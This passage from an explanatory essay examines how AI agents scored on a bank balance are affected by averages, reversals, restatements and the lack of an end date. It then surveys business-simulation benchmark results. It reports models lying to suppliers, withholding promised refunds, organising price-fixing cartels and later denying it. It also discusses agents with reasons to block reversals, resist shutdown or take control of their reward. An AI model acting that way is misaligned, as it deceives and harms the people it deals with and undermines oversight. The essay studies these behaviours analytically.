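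| One week's cut at year-end | €80 billion | €95 billion | €99.6 billion |
| One week's cut at every quarter-end | €80 billion | €80 billion | €98.5 billion |

The industry groups GFMA, IIF and ISDA opposed daily or monthly averages. They argued that collecting the figures would be a significant burden, and that there was too little evidence of window dressing to justify it. They pointed out that banks can already report the indicators at each quarter-end. Quarter-end figures would be easier to collect, but as the table shows, a bank willing to shrink four times a year could still get the full benefit. The evidence of window dressing in derivatives also seems stronger than the groups acknowledged, although the case for including every indicator may be weaker.

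The United States has moved in the same direction. The Federal Reserve (2023) proposed averaging daily or monthly values for some indicators that it measured on a single date. In March 2026 it withdrew that plan and proposed another, *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), which would again use averages for certain indicators to reduce banks' incentive to make temporary changes at year-end. The new proposal would also make the steps between bands less steep, so a bank would gain less by staying just below a threshold.

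An average would also help with a shop agent that tries to improve one day's figure. If the agent puts off a $300 bill from day 10 to day 11, its final balance rises by $300 but its 10-day average rises by only $30. Averages suit banks better than shops, though, because a bank that keeps its derivatives low all year has become smaller, which is what the regulators are trying to measure, while a shop that keeps its balance high all year may just have taken out a loan.

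### When there is no last day

Everything so far applies to runs that end, as the vending tests do. An owner who just says "maximise the balance" may have no end date in mind. The final balance is then undefined, because there is no *T* at which to read it.

Adding up the daily balances doesn't solve the problem. If the honest shop trades for ever, the sum grows without limit, and so does the sum for a shop that earns $40 a day. A goal that compares only the two infinite totals can't rank the second shop higher. One solution is to compare the running totals and prefer whichever shop eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. Another is to discount later balances. With γ at 0.99, the discounted sum is 247,500 for the $20 shop and 445,500 for the $40 shop, so the $40 shop ranks higher.

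Discounting can represent uncertainty about when the balance will be read. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the owner closes the shop. The expected final balance is then proportional to the discounted sum with γ = 0.99. For the $20 shop, the expected closing date is day 100 and the expected final balance is $2,500. An agent that thinks it could be switched off at any time might therefore reasonably act as if it discounted the future, even if its goal refers only to the final balance.

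But discounting works only if the balance grows more slowly than the discount shrinks it. Suppose the agent can put its cash into stock that gains 2% a day, and the goal discounts by 1% a day. A dollar invested for one more day is worth 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, times as much to the agent as a dollar banked now. The same is true every day, so the agent always does better by waiting. But if it always waits, its money never reaches the account and its score is zero. If the stock gained only half a percent a day, the agent should bank the money at once.

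A real vending business would not grow at 2% a day for long, because it would run out of customers. Once its returns fell below the discount rate, the agent would have a reason to hold cash. The problem is more serious for an agent with many investment opportunities and little or no discounting.

The philosopher John Pollock described the same difficulty in 1983 with a puzzle about wine, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. Ordinary fine wine improves for a time and then goes bad, but EverBetter wine keeps improving for ever. When should we drink a bottle of it? Any day we choose is worse than the next, but if we always wait, we never drink it. An agent that can choose when a steadily growing balance is read has the same problem.

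Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss related puzzles and conclude that some choices have no best option, only better and worse ones. In one of their examples, God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If extra years add less and less value and the total has an upper limit, you can get close to that limit by asking for a very large number. If every extra year is worth the same, there is no limit. Two years is still a better request than one, but there is no single answer to what you should choose. The maximum field size would set an upper limit on a balance.

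It also matters whether the agent can commit itself. In another of their puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She wants as much apple as possible, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the others, taking one more seems better. If she can bind herself to taking the first million and then stopping, she gets plenty of apple and stays in Eden. A plan she is free to revise doesn't help, because after a million pieces she has the same reason to take another. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if her present choices have no effect on her later ones, she can be rational at every step and still be expelled.

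An agent that decides each evening whether to cash in or wait may have the same trouble. It could do well by fixing a date at the start, but only if it can't change the date later. An owner who names *T* in the instruction makes that commitment for the agent.

Steady growth doesn't guarantee a good final balance. In a puzzle called "Rouble trouble", a bank offers a man ten numbered roubles at 12:00 if he burns the lowest-numbered one he has. It repeats the offer at 12:30, at 12:45 and so on, halving the gap each time, which allows infinitely many offers before 1:00. If he accepts them all, his pile grows by nine roubles each time, but at 1:00 he has nothing, because he has burned every rouble at some point along the way. In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, Barrett and Arntzenius describe a related case in which an agent that takes the largest profit on every transaction ends up worse off than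 one that takes the smallest.

No bank could process infinitely many transactions in an hour, so this isn't a practical danger. But it does show that the trend in a balance doesn't determine the final balance, since the man's balance rose at every step, without limit, and was still zero at the end.

In *Against Optimality*, Pollock later made a broader argument that doesn't need infinite time or wine. He pointed out that an agent can usually improve a plan by adding something useful to the end of it. A robot might judge that delivering a document to office 1 is better than delivering it to office 2. But delivering it to office 2 and then recharging its battery may be better than only delivering it to office 1, and delivering it to office 1 and then recharging may be better still. If an agent could adopt only a plan that beat every alternative, it could hardly ever adopt one.

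A plan for the agent's entire existence couldn't be extended in this way, but no realistic agent could work one out. Even an agent that considered only 300 yes-or-no facts about the world would have to prepare for about 10⁹⁰ situations. Pollock therefore proposes that an agent should combine the plans it has adopted so far into one master plan and look for changes that would improve it. A shop agent can then work without first proving that no better plan exists. But it still can't use this method to decide when to drink the EverBetter wine, because it can always see that waiting another day would be an improvement.

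## When does a later reversal matter to the agent?

In the second version of the $500 account, two of the ten closing balances include the mistaken million: $1,000,580 on day 4 and $1,000,600 on day 5. The bank takes the million back on day 6. Whether that matters to the agent depends on which closing balances its goal counts.

### Two closings with a million

Suppose that in a third version the bank takes back more than its million, emptying the account on day 6, and the shop never trades again. Every closing balance from then on is zero.

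| Goal | Honest trade only | Million reversed on day 6 | Account emptied on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 balance | $600 | $1,000,600 | $1,000,600 |
| Peak | $700 | $1,000,600 | $1,000,600 |
| Final balance | $700 | $700 | $0 |
| Time-integrated balance | 6,100 dollar-days | 2,006,100 dollar-days | 2,002,800 dollar-days |
| Average balance | $610 | $200,610 | $200,280 |

An agent scored on its final balance gets $700 with or without the mistake. If it knew the bank would reverse the credit in time, it would have no use for the credit. An agent scored on its peak balance scores about 1,400 times higher with the mistake, and the reversal doesn't lower that score.

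In the last column, the shop has lost all its money and its business, yet its time-integrated balance is still more than 300 times that of the honest shop. Losing everything on day 6 removes only 3,300 dollar-days from the total, the sum of the five closing balances the shop would have had if it had stayed honest. To cancel the benefit of the million, the bank would have to hold the account about $400,000 below its honest level at each of those five closings. No later penalty would lower a peak that the owner has already read.

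These results depend on the bank recording the balance once a day. Paxos's 300 trillion mistaken tokens existed for about 22 minutes, so a daily reading would very probably have missed them. A goal based on the balance at every moment would have included them in the peak.

### A reversal that could come at any time

An agent would rarely know the date of a reversal in advance, so a simple model treats the date as random. An unbacked entry of size *X* appears at the start of a run of length *T*, and while it remains, the bank may reverse it at any moment, at a constant rate *r* per day. The chance that the entry is still there after *t* days is exp(−*rt*). If *r* is 0.5 per day, the bank reverses 39% of entries within the first day, and the average entry lasts two days.

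The table shows how much the entry adds to each score on average, leaving out ordinary trade and assuming that every moment counts.

| Goal | Expected gain | If *X* = $1,000,000, *r* = 0.5 and *T* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak reading | *X* | $1,000,000 |
| Final balance | *X*·exp(−*rT*) | about $6,700 |
| Time-integrated balance | *X*(1 − exp(−*rT*))/*r* | about 1,990,000 dollar-days |

The peak gains the full amount as soon as the entry appears. The final balance gains it only if the entry lasts all ten days, which has about a 0.7% chance. The time-integrated balance gains the entry's size multiplied by its expected duration. In a very long run, that comes to *X*/*r*, or 2,000,000 dollar-days here.

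Suppose the bank improves its checks and doubles *r* to 1 a day. The expected gain in the final balance drops from $6,700 to $45. The gain in the time-integrated balance only halves, to about 1,000,000 dollar-days, and the gain in the peak doesn't change. Faster reversal therefore strongly deters an agent whose goal is a high final balance, but doesn't deter one whose goal is a high peak balance.

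The low figure for the final balance also depends on the entry appearing ten days before the reading. If it appears later, the bank has less time to catch it, and *T* in the formula becomes the time left before the reading.

| Entry appears | Expected gain in final balance | Expected gain in time-integrated balance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days before the end | about $6,700 | about 1,990,000 dollar-days |
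| 1 day before the end | about $607,000 | about 787,000 dollar-days |
| 1 hour before the end | about $979,000 | about 41,000 dollar-days |

So a final balance protects well against errors early in the run but poorly against errors near the end, including innocent ones. If a clerk types four extra zeros an hour before the owner checks the account, an agent that did nothing wrong will probably get an absurdly high score.

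Assuming a constant rate also overstates how reliably banks catch errors. In practice, banks tend to find an error early or miss it for a long time. If the bank never notices one such error in ten and reverses the other nine at a rate of 0.5 a day, the expected gain in the final balance after ten days is about $106,000, almost all of it from the unnoticed errors. That is nearly 16 times the figure in the simple model.

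### Who has a reason to stop the reversal

Suppose that after closing on day 5, the agent could prevent the bank from reversing the million. The benefit to the agent would depend heavily on its goal.

| Goal | Gain from stopping the reversal | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 balance | Nothing | It has already ended |
| Peak | $100 | At closing on day 10 |
| Final balance | $1,000,000 | At closing on day 10 |
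| Time-integrated balance | 5,000,000 dollar-days | It shrinks with each closing and ends on day 10 |
| Sum of daily balances, with no last day | No limit | Never |

The $100 in the second row arises because honest trade would keep adding to the false balance, which would reach $1,000,700 on day 10. Without that $100, an agent scored on its peak balance would have no reason to resist losing the million. An agent scored on its final balance needs the entry only at the last closing, so it would lose nothing if the money vanished on day 6 and came back on day 10. An agent with a time-integrated goal loses score at every closing without the million.

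A goal with no end date gives the agent the most lasting reason to prevent a reversal. An agent that discounts future balances by about 1% a day would value a $1 million entry at about 2 million discounted dollar-days if the bank reverses such entries at a rate of 0.5 a day, and at 100 million if the entry is permanent. Securing the entry would therefore make it worth about 50 times as much to the agent.

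The result is more extreme if the goal is the average balance over an unending run. A false million that lasts two days, or even a century, adds nothing to that average, because any finite period is a vanishing share of the run. If the error is never reversed, it adds the full $1,000,000, so this agent has a strong reason to make it permanent.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reaches the related conclusion that agents maximising their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. The thesis's proofs are about what reward functions tend to encourage, so they describe a tendency among ideal agents and don't show how a particular shop agent will behave. The thesis also leaves open whether and when such agents would tend to take power away from others.

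*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an agent that has taken control of its own reward. It compares the agent to a trained bear that grows strong enough to take the fish out of its trainer's hand. A bear that wants one fish can then walk away, but an agent that maximises all the reward it will ever receive also has to keep the supply going. It therefore has reason to prevent people from switching it off or undoing the change, and to secure the electricity and spare parts its computer needs. The argument assumes that the agent wants reward for its own sake, which, as Turner pointed out, training doesn't guarantee. It also assumes that the agent counts reward into the distant future.

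An agent that stops counting its balance sooner has less reason to protect it from later reversal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a system that wants high reward only on its current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward. It might not care very much what happens after it has rewarded itself, including whether anyone finds out. How dangerous it is depends partly on how long it thinks the episode is. A system that expects its reward after one short task has little time to do anything drastic, while one that treats its whole period of use as a single episode has far more time.

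This is one attraction of myopia, which means building agents that care only about the near future. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) discusses myopia among several ways to keep agents from interfering with their reward, and raises concerns about each. A shop's agent that looks only one day ahead would defend a false entry for at most a day, but it would also never buy a card reader that takes a week to pay for itself.

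#### When the agent can't be sure it has succeeded

So far the agent has known its own score, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that real agents are never completely certain of theirs. IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, quotes his argument in an article on his book *Superintelligence*. An AI told to make a million paperclips has only uncertain evidence that it has made them. If it reasons sensibly about probability, it will never set the chance of failure at exactly zero, so it should keep making paperclips to reduce that chance. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the same chapter, makes the same point with a goal of only ten paperclips. The agent always expects to gain more from trying to become more certain that it has made ten than from stopping.

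Suppose an agent's goal is for its balance to reach $1,000,000 at least once, and on day 4 the app shows $1,000,580. If the app is right and the goal refers to the balance it shows, the agent has met its goal and has no reason to care what happens to the money on day 6. But the app might be wrong, or the goal might refer to some other record. Keeping the million in the account until next week gives the agent more chances to have met its goal, so it has at least a slight reason to do so.

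How far the agent would act on this reason depends on what else it values. If its goal is a high final balance, any money it spends on extra certainty counts against that goal. Removing a one-in-a-million doubt about a $1,000,000 gain is worth $1, so the agent should not pay $2 for another check. An agent that only needs to have reached a million once has no further use for its money, so it may as well spend all of it on making sure.

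The agent could be allowed to stop at, say, 95% confidence, though Bostrom replied that it might still reach 95% by a method no person would have chosen. IEET's article leaves the question open, since it's hard to know how seriously to take such remote possibilities. For balances, a stated date seems to remove much of the difficulty. Once day 5 is over, the agent can't change what its balance was that day, although somebody can still change what the ledger shows for it.

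### Correcting a ledger and restating it

A bank can undo the clerk's mistake in two ways. It can post a correcting entry, a new line dated day 6 that takes $1,000,000 off the account. The mistaken credit then stays in the history, and the recorded balance for day 5 is still $1,000,600. Or the bank can restate the account, changing the recorded balance for day 5 to $600.

| What the ledger shows on day 10 | After a correcting entry | After a restatement |
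|---|---|---|
| Balance on day 5 | $1,000,600 | $600 |
| Balance on day 6 | $620 | $620 |
| Peak | $1,000,600 | $700 |
| Final balance | $700 | $700 |
| Time-integrated balance | 2,006,100 dollar-days | 6,100 dollar-days |

For an agent scored on its final balance, the two methods are equivalent. For the other agents, it matters whether the goal refers to what the ledger showed at the time or what it now shows for that time. An agent that wants the ledger to show a high balance when day 5 arrives can ignore a later restatement. But if it wants the ledger to keep showing a high balance for day 5, a restatement would undo its success, so it has a reason to protect the old record for as long as anyone might change it. An owner who uses the bank's history on day 10 to work out the peak balance is using the second kind of goal, probably without having thought about it.

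Payment companies usually post correcting entries. Adyen books a new entry when a shop wins back a disputed card payment, and another if American Express reopens the case, according to its *Dispute timeframes*. An $80 sale can therefore produce four entries: $80 in, $80 out, $80 in and $80 out. The shop ends with nothing from the sale, but the history shows which days it had the money.

#### Bitcoin's 184 billion coins

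On 15 August 2010, a single transaction created about 184 billion bitcoins, nearly 9,000 times the total the system's rules allow. Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident* explains that the transaction paid about 92.2 billion coins to each of two addresses. The software was supposed to reject transactions that paid out more coins than they took in, but it added the two amounts in a field too small for the total. The sum wrapped round to a negative number, as Bitcoin Institute's *Bitcoin v0.3.10* (2010) describes, and so passed the check.

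Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, warned users not to trust any transaction made after 17:05 UTC, when the faulty block joined the chain. The warning covered honest payments too, because nobody yet knew which of them would be reversed.

Nakamoto needed a rival chain to remove the coins, because each block builds on the one before it and computers on the network accept the valid chain that represents the most work, usually the longest. Within five hours of the discovery, Nakamoto released software that rejected the faulty block, and miners who installed it began to build again from the block before. Others kept extending the old chain. At 08:20 the next morning, about 15 hours after the error, the new chain overtook the old one, according to Learn Bitcoin, an educational site. The network then dropped the faulty block and the 52 blocks on top of it.

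This was a restatement, because the transaction never took place on the chain that everyone now uses. Even the half bitcoin that its maker spent on it is still unspent there. Blockchain.com's page *Bitcoin Block 74,638* lists outputs of 102 bitcoins for the block now in that position, but its caption attributes the 184 billion coins to that block, when they came from the one it replaced.

An agent that controlled one of the two addresses would have had a balance of 92.2 billion bitcoins for most of a night, according to the ledger at the time. That would have been one of the highest balances ever recorded in any currency, but today's ledger gives the agent's balance that night as zero.

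The restatement also removed valid entries. Each block had earned its miner 50 new bitcoins, so the miners of the 53 abandoned blocks lost 2,650 bitcoins in total, while the miners of the replacement blocks received rewards instead. Ordinary payments could go into the new chain again, but until they did, their recipients didn't have the money.

#### Why Flow kept its history

The operators of the Flow blockchain faced the same choice in December 2025, after an attacker counterfeited its tokens. Flow's *Flow Security Incident 27th December* (2026) puts the counterfeits of its main token at about 88 billion. The computers that run the network halted it within six hours of the attacker's first transaction. One proposal was to restore the ledger from a checkpoint, a copy saved before the attack, which would have erased every transaction honest users had made since. Exchanges and links to other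 blockchains kept their own records of those transactions, and those records would no longer have matched the restored ledger.

Flow kept the history and removed the counterfeit tokens with new entries. It temporarily restricted 1,060 addresses when the network restarted, and more than 99.99% of accounts regained full use. Flow's *Final Remediation Update Regarding The Flow Security Incident* (2026) reports that Flow had destroyed 87.4 billion counterfeit tokens by 30 January. The Ethereum developers' change after the attack on The DAO similarly moved balances from one block onwards and left the earlier blocks unchanged.

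This kind of correction does less harm to honest users, but it permanently leaves the false balances in the record. Flow's method would have been the better of the two for an agent whose goal refers to past balances.

### When a credit becomes final

The bank's mistake in the $500 account is unusual, but a balance can also include credits that the bank posted intentionally and may still reverse.

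US law requires some of these credits. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) sets out what happens when a customer reports, for example, a $400 transfer that they never made. The bank has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 calendar days (90 in some cases) if it gives the customer a provisional credit in the meantime. It may hold back up to $50 if it has reason to suspect an unauthorised transfer, but must give the customer full use of the rest. If it finds no error, it can take the credit back, but must then honour certain payments for five business days without charging overdraft fees.

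Suppose the bank credits the full $400 after 14 days and takes it back after 45. The customer's time-integrated balance rises by 12,400 dollar-days, and a reading on day 30 includes the whole $400. But it is hard to call the entry unbacked, because the bank chose to post it and would have paid out the money on request. These rules would not cover the shop's million, because they protect consumers and apply when the customer reports an error, not when a bank finds its own error.

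Cheques work in a similar way. A bank often credits a cheque before it has collected the money from the bank that must pay it, and can take the credit back if the cheque bounces. The West Virginia Legislature's *Right of charge-back or refund*, the state's version of a rule in the Uniform Commercial Code (a model law that US states enact), allows this even if the customer has used the money. If a shop pays in a bad cheque for $1,000 and spends $700 of it, the bank can still deduct the full $1,000. The bank loses this right once the payment it receives for the cheque becomes final.

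Card sales stay reversible for longer. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the cardholder's bank can send it back to the shop's card processor, which takes the amount out of the shop's account if the dispute is valid. The shop can contest this chargeback with evidence such as proof of delivery. If the shop's account is empty, the processor bears the loss, according to Visa's *Dispute Management Guidelines for Visa Merchants* (2024).

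The time limits for disputing a card payment can extend well past the sale. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* describes a limit for goods that never arrive because the seller has gone bankrupt. The customer's bank had 120 days to dispute the payment, counted from the last date the customer expected delivery. A shop that took payment in January for goods due at the end of June could therefore lose the money in October. A vending machine delivers at once, so its exposure is smaller, but some of the card sales in a final balance may still be open to dispute when the owner reads it.

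At some point the law has to let people rely on a payment. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) defines final settlement as the irrevocable and unconditional transfer of an asset, or the discharge of an obligation under the terms of the contract. The standards apply to central counterparties, firms that stand between buyers and sellers in a financial market. If such a firm could not rely on payments it had received, one failure could spread to everyone who traded through it.

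Under a "zero-hour" rule, a court could once treat a bankrupt company as insolvent from the midnight before it failed, and so reverse payments it had settled earlier that day. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes in an assessment of the Australian exchange's clearing house that the law now prevents a payment settled on the day of a failure from being reversed solely because of the insolvency.

In the model, finality brings the rate of reversal close to zero from a known moment onward. Even so, a court can leave a mistaken payment in place and order the recipient to pay the same amount back. The sender then has a claim to repayment rather than a power to cancel the payment. Bithumb had to rely on such claims once its winners had sold their coins. The difference matters to an agent with a goal about the stored balance, because a claim doesn't change that balance until somebody enforces it.

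Bitcoin has no built-in rule for when a payment becomes final. A payment becomes harder to reverse as more blocks are added after it. Sellers commonly treat six blocks as enough, but in 2010 the network reversed 53 blocks.

### Goods bought before the reversal

Suppose a shop agent with a purchasing-power goal spends $50,000 of the mistaken million on stock on day 5. When the bank takes back the full million on day 6, the account closes at −$49,380. The shop has $50,000 worth of stock and owes the bank $49,380, so its net worth is $620, the same as honest trade would have produced. If the bank can collect the debt, the shop has gained nothing.

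The bank often can't collect all of it. The agent's gain is roughly the amount it spent multiplied by the share that nobody recovers. Bithumb recovered 93% from its sellers within a day, and at that rate the gain on $50,000 would be $3,500. If the shop has no other assets and the stock is gone, the gain could be the whole $50,000.

What happens to the goods depends on who has them. The supplier may be able to stop a delivery still on its way. If the stock is in the shop, courts in England and the United States can sometimes let the bank claim it as a substitute for the money, and the bank can sue for the debt in any case. These courts generally protect a person who bought the goods from the shop honestly and for a fair price. Nobody can recover food that has been eaten or a service that has been performed.

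Reversing a payment doesn't bring back the goods. In a card dispute, the cardholder's bank can get the payment back while whoever received the goods still has them. Visa warns shops that they can lose both the money and the merchandise.

Flow's figures show that the unrecoverable part can be small compared with the recoverable part. Flow estimates the damage at about $3.9 million, the value that the attacker moved off the network before the halt. This probably understates what the attacker obtained. Flow's timeline mentions heavy selling of counterfeit tokens on exchanges, and in its January report Flow could account for the return of fewer than half of the 1.09 billion tokens sent to them. Even so, the attacker got nothing for nearly all the counterfeits, because the attacker never managed to exchange them.

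A purchase can also be worth something to the agent even if it has to give the goods back. If the shop buys a delivery van on day 5 and the bank takes it on day 8, the shop has still had the use of it for three days. Those three days count toward a goal that measures the use of goods throughout the run, but not toward one that measures the goods held at the end.

An agent that wants goods therefore has a reason to oppose the reversal only until it has spent the money. After that, it has a reason to resist the bank's claim for repayment, and that reason can last much longer, as it did for the sellers whom Bithumb sued.

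## What do AI agents do when told to maximise a balance?

A perfect maximiser of a peak balance would have no reason to avoid a reversal after the peak. Real AI agents are harder to predict. The best evidence comes from simulated businesses in which developers score language models on money, and not all developers count the money the same way.

### What each test counts

In the original *Vending-Bench*, unsold stock counts at its wholesale price, so an agent loses very little by ordering too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a net worth of $2,218 over five runs, while a person who spent five hours on the task reached $844. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, even though it had plenty in storage. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini ended with more than the opening $500 in cash. If the test had counted only cash,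 that run would have ranked above the one with the highest net worth.

The original test also stopped after 2,000 messages instead of on a fixed date. Each tool call moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, so the number of days an agent traded depended on which tools it used and how often. The longest run, by o3-mini, lasted 222 days. So in principle, an agent could have influenced the date on which its net worth was measured.

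Andon Labs changed both rules in Vending-Bench 2. The score is now the bank balance after one simulated year, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. This rule rewards an agent for running down its stock before the last day, and it doesn't subtract what the business owes. If a customer is due a $5 refund and the agent never pays it, the final balance is $5 higher, unless the business loses later sales because the customer is unhappy.

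*AutoVend* counts stock in the score at full cost, including stock still on its way, until it expires 30 or 90 days after reaching the warehouse. Expired stock counts for nothing. An agent could therefore finish with a warehouse full of drinks that expire the next morning and still get full credit for them. Rent makes hoarding slightly expensive, at 300 yuan a day for 10,000 spare units, when the agent starts with 40,000 yuan. Four of the five language models tested did worse than a simple program that managed stock by fixed rules.

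The fourth test, *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), has no stock. Models run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The company sells subscriptions, and the score is the cash on hand at the end. A subscription business is valuable largely because its customers will go on paying, and the score doesn't count those future payments. Claude Opus 4.8 won many customers early on, became more passive once it had built up some cash, and had no customers from partway through the simulation. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers throughout. Both finished their best runs above $1 million, which only one other model managed, but a buyer would probably pay much more for the company that still had customers. All the models finished below a rule-based program here too.

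Suppose a business ends its run with $1,000 in the bank, $600 of fresh stock, $100 of expired stock and $50 of refunds it has promised but not paid. The original Vending-Bench rule would score it at $1,700 and the AutoVend rule at $1,600. The Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench rules would give $1,000, and none of the four rules would subtract the $50 owed in refunds.

### Refunds and invented quotes

The Vending-Bench 2 prompt is unusually forceful about the goal: "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" (quoted in Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). The prompt also describes the machine, the fee and the way customers pay, so Claude World isn't quite right to call this line the model's single instruction. But the prompt contains no measure of success that competes with the balance.

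Customers in the simulation can demand refunds at any time, and each refund lowers the balance. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026 with a mean of $8,018. Claude World recounts that along the way it promised a customer a refund, didn't send the money, and later counted "Refund Avoidance" among its successes. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports similar behaviour in two later models, with Opus 5.5 refusing refunds and Grok 4.7 refusing most of them.

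The same report has the clearest evidence of lying to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see then, or if the model's reasoning showed it had made the number up. Each of the three models ran the business alone six times, and all three told such lies.

On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The competitor matched the invented price. On day 200 of another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old one had charged the resulting prices "for months", though it had dealt with the old one for about three weeks. Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45, when the wholesaler's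 real price was $2.55 and Grok had only asked for $2.45.

Some of this may work better in a simulation than in a real market. A language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because such a supplier can reward promises that no real business would accept. They built CEO-Bench so that fixed rules determine nearly every outcome. A high balance in Vending-Bench 2 may therefore partly measure how well one language model can talk another into a discount. The lies were still deliberate, but the money they brought in is a poor guide to what they would earn elsewhere.

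### Cartels, and the fraud that Fable 5 refused

Andon Labs also runs an "Arena" version, in which several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Each agent is still scored on its own balance. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement that took the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so.

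Collusion then varied from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than its predecessors, and found no case of deception by it. The next model, Claude Fable 5, was worse, and was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

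Five runs are very few, so Andon Labs added 24 in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This suggests that Fable 5 is more prone to collusion, but if the two models were equally prone, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs found that the share of its emails aimed at coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

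At one point Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, so the instruction to do whatever it takes did not make it a pure maximiser of its balance.

Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect rather than conduct that does the most harm. A false claim to an insurer is easier to spot than a quiet agreement on prices. The few available cases fit this explanation, but Fable 5's training may instead have included many more examples of refusing fraud than of refusing to collude. A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by offering the model a chance to commit undetectable fraud and a chance to join a cartel that would certainly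 be discovered.

By the autumn the pattern had changed again. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, but still lied to suppliers.

### Does misconduct pay?

A reader of these stories might conclude that an agent has to cheat to get a high balance. The scores don't support this.

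| Model | Mean final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids; joined or proposed cartels in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion |
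| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices that matched reality |

Most of the descriptions come from Andon Labs, and the invented bids from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Of the two models with no reported lies, one has the highest balance in the table and the other has the lowest. The table shows that a model can get the best score so far without lying, but it can't show how much lying would change a given model's balance, because the models differ in many ways besides honesty.

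A model that invents quotes is looking for a shortcut, even though no model has yet earned most of the profit available by honest means. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra made. The most successful models used their tools at a steady rate all year and found good prices by bargaining persistently or looking for better suppliers.

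The wording can't explain all of the misconduct, because Astra got the same test and told no lies. How much it does explain is unclear. "Do whatever it takes" sounds like permission, and an employee given that instruction might also wonder how literally to take it. Running the same models with a milder instruction would show how much the wording contributes.

The models may also not believe that the business is real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, recognised the test and correctly recalled from the original paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. But it then took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It ordered too little at a time to get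 wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and finished 12th.

This kind of suspicion makes the results hard to apply to a real shop. A model might be more careful with real customers, because they can be hurt, or more careful in a test, because it expects someone to read its emails. TechRepublic notes that the result for Opus 5 doesn't prove the model would act the same way in a live business.

Tests with real money have mostly been less dramatic. In an earlier trial at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, according to Futurism, a Claude agent that started with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost its money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs now invent their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. By early December 2026, eight of them had made 11 sales combined, and each had lost money, for a total of $1,142. The largest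 loss was $503, at a business that prints funeral programmes.

### Did any agent change the ledger?

In every case above, the agent raised its balance, or tried to, through dealings with other people or agents. It lied about a price or withheld a refund, and the simulated bank correctly recorded the money the agent gained or kept. None of these agents entered a false credit, edited a stored balance or faked a bank feed.

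This is weaker evidence of restraint than it may seem, because the tests give agents little opportunity to alter the recorded balance directly. In the original *Vending-Bench*, the agent has a tool for checking its balance but none for editing it. Its other tools send emails, search the web and show what is in storage. A second agent acts for it in the physical world and can fill the vending machine, collect cash and set prices. *AutoVend* lets the agent run its own searches on the operating records, but with read-only access. CEO-Bench gives the agent more freedom by letting it write and run programs and search a database of 19 tables. But the database tool is meant for queries, and the 34 tools provided are for running a company.

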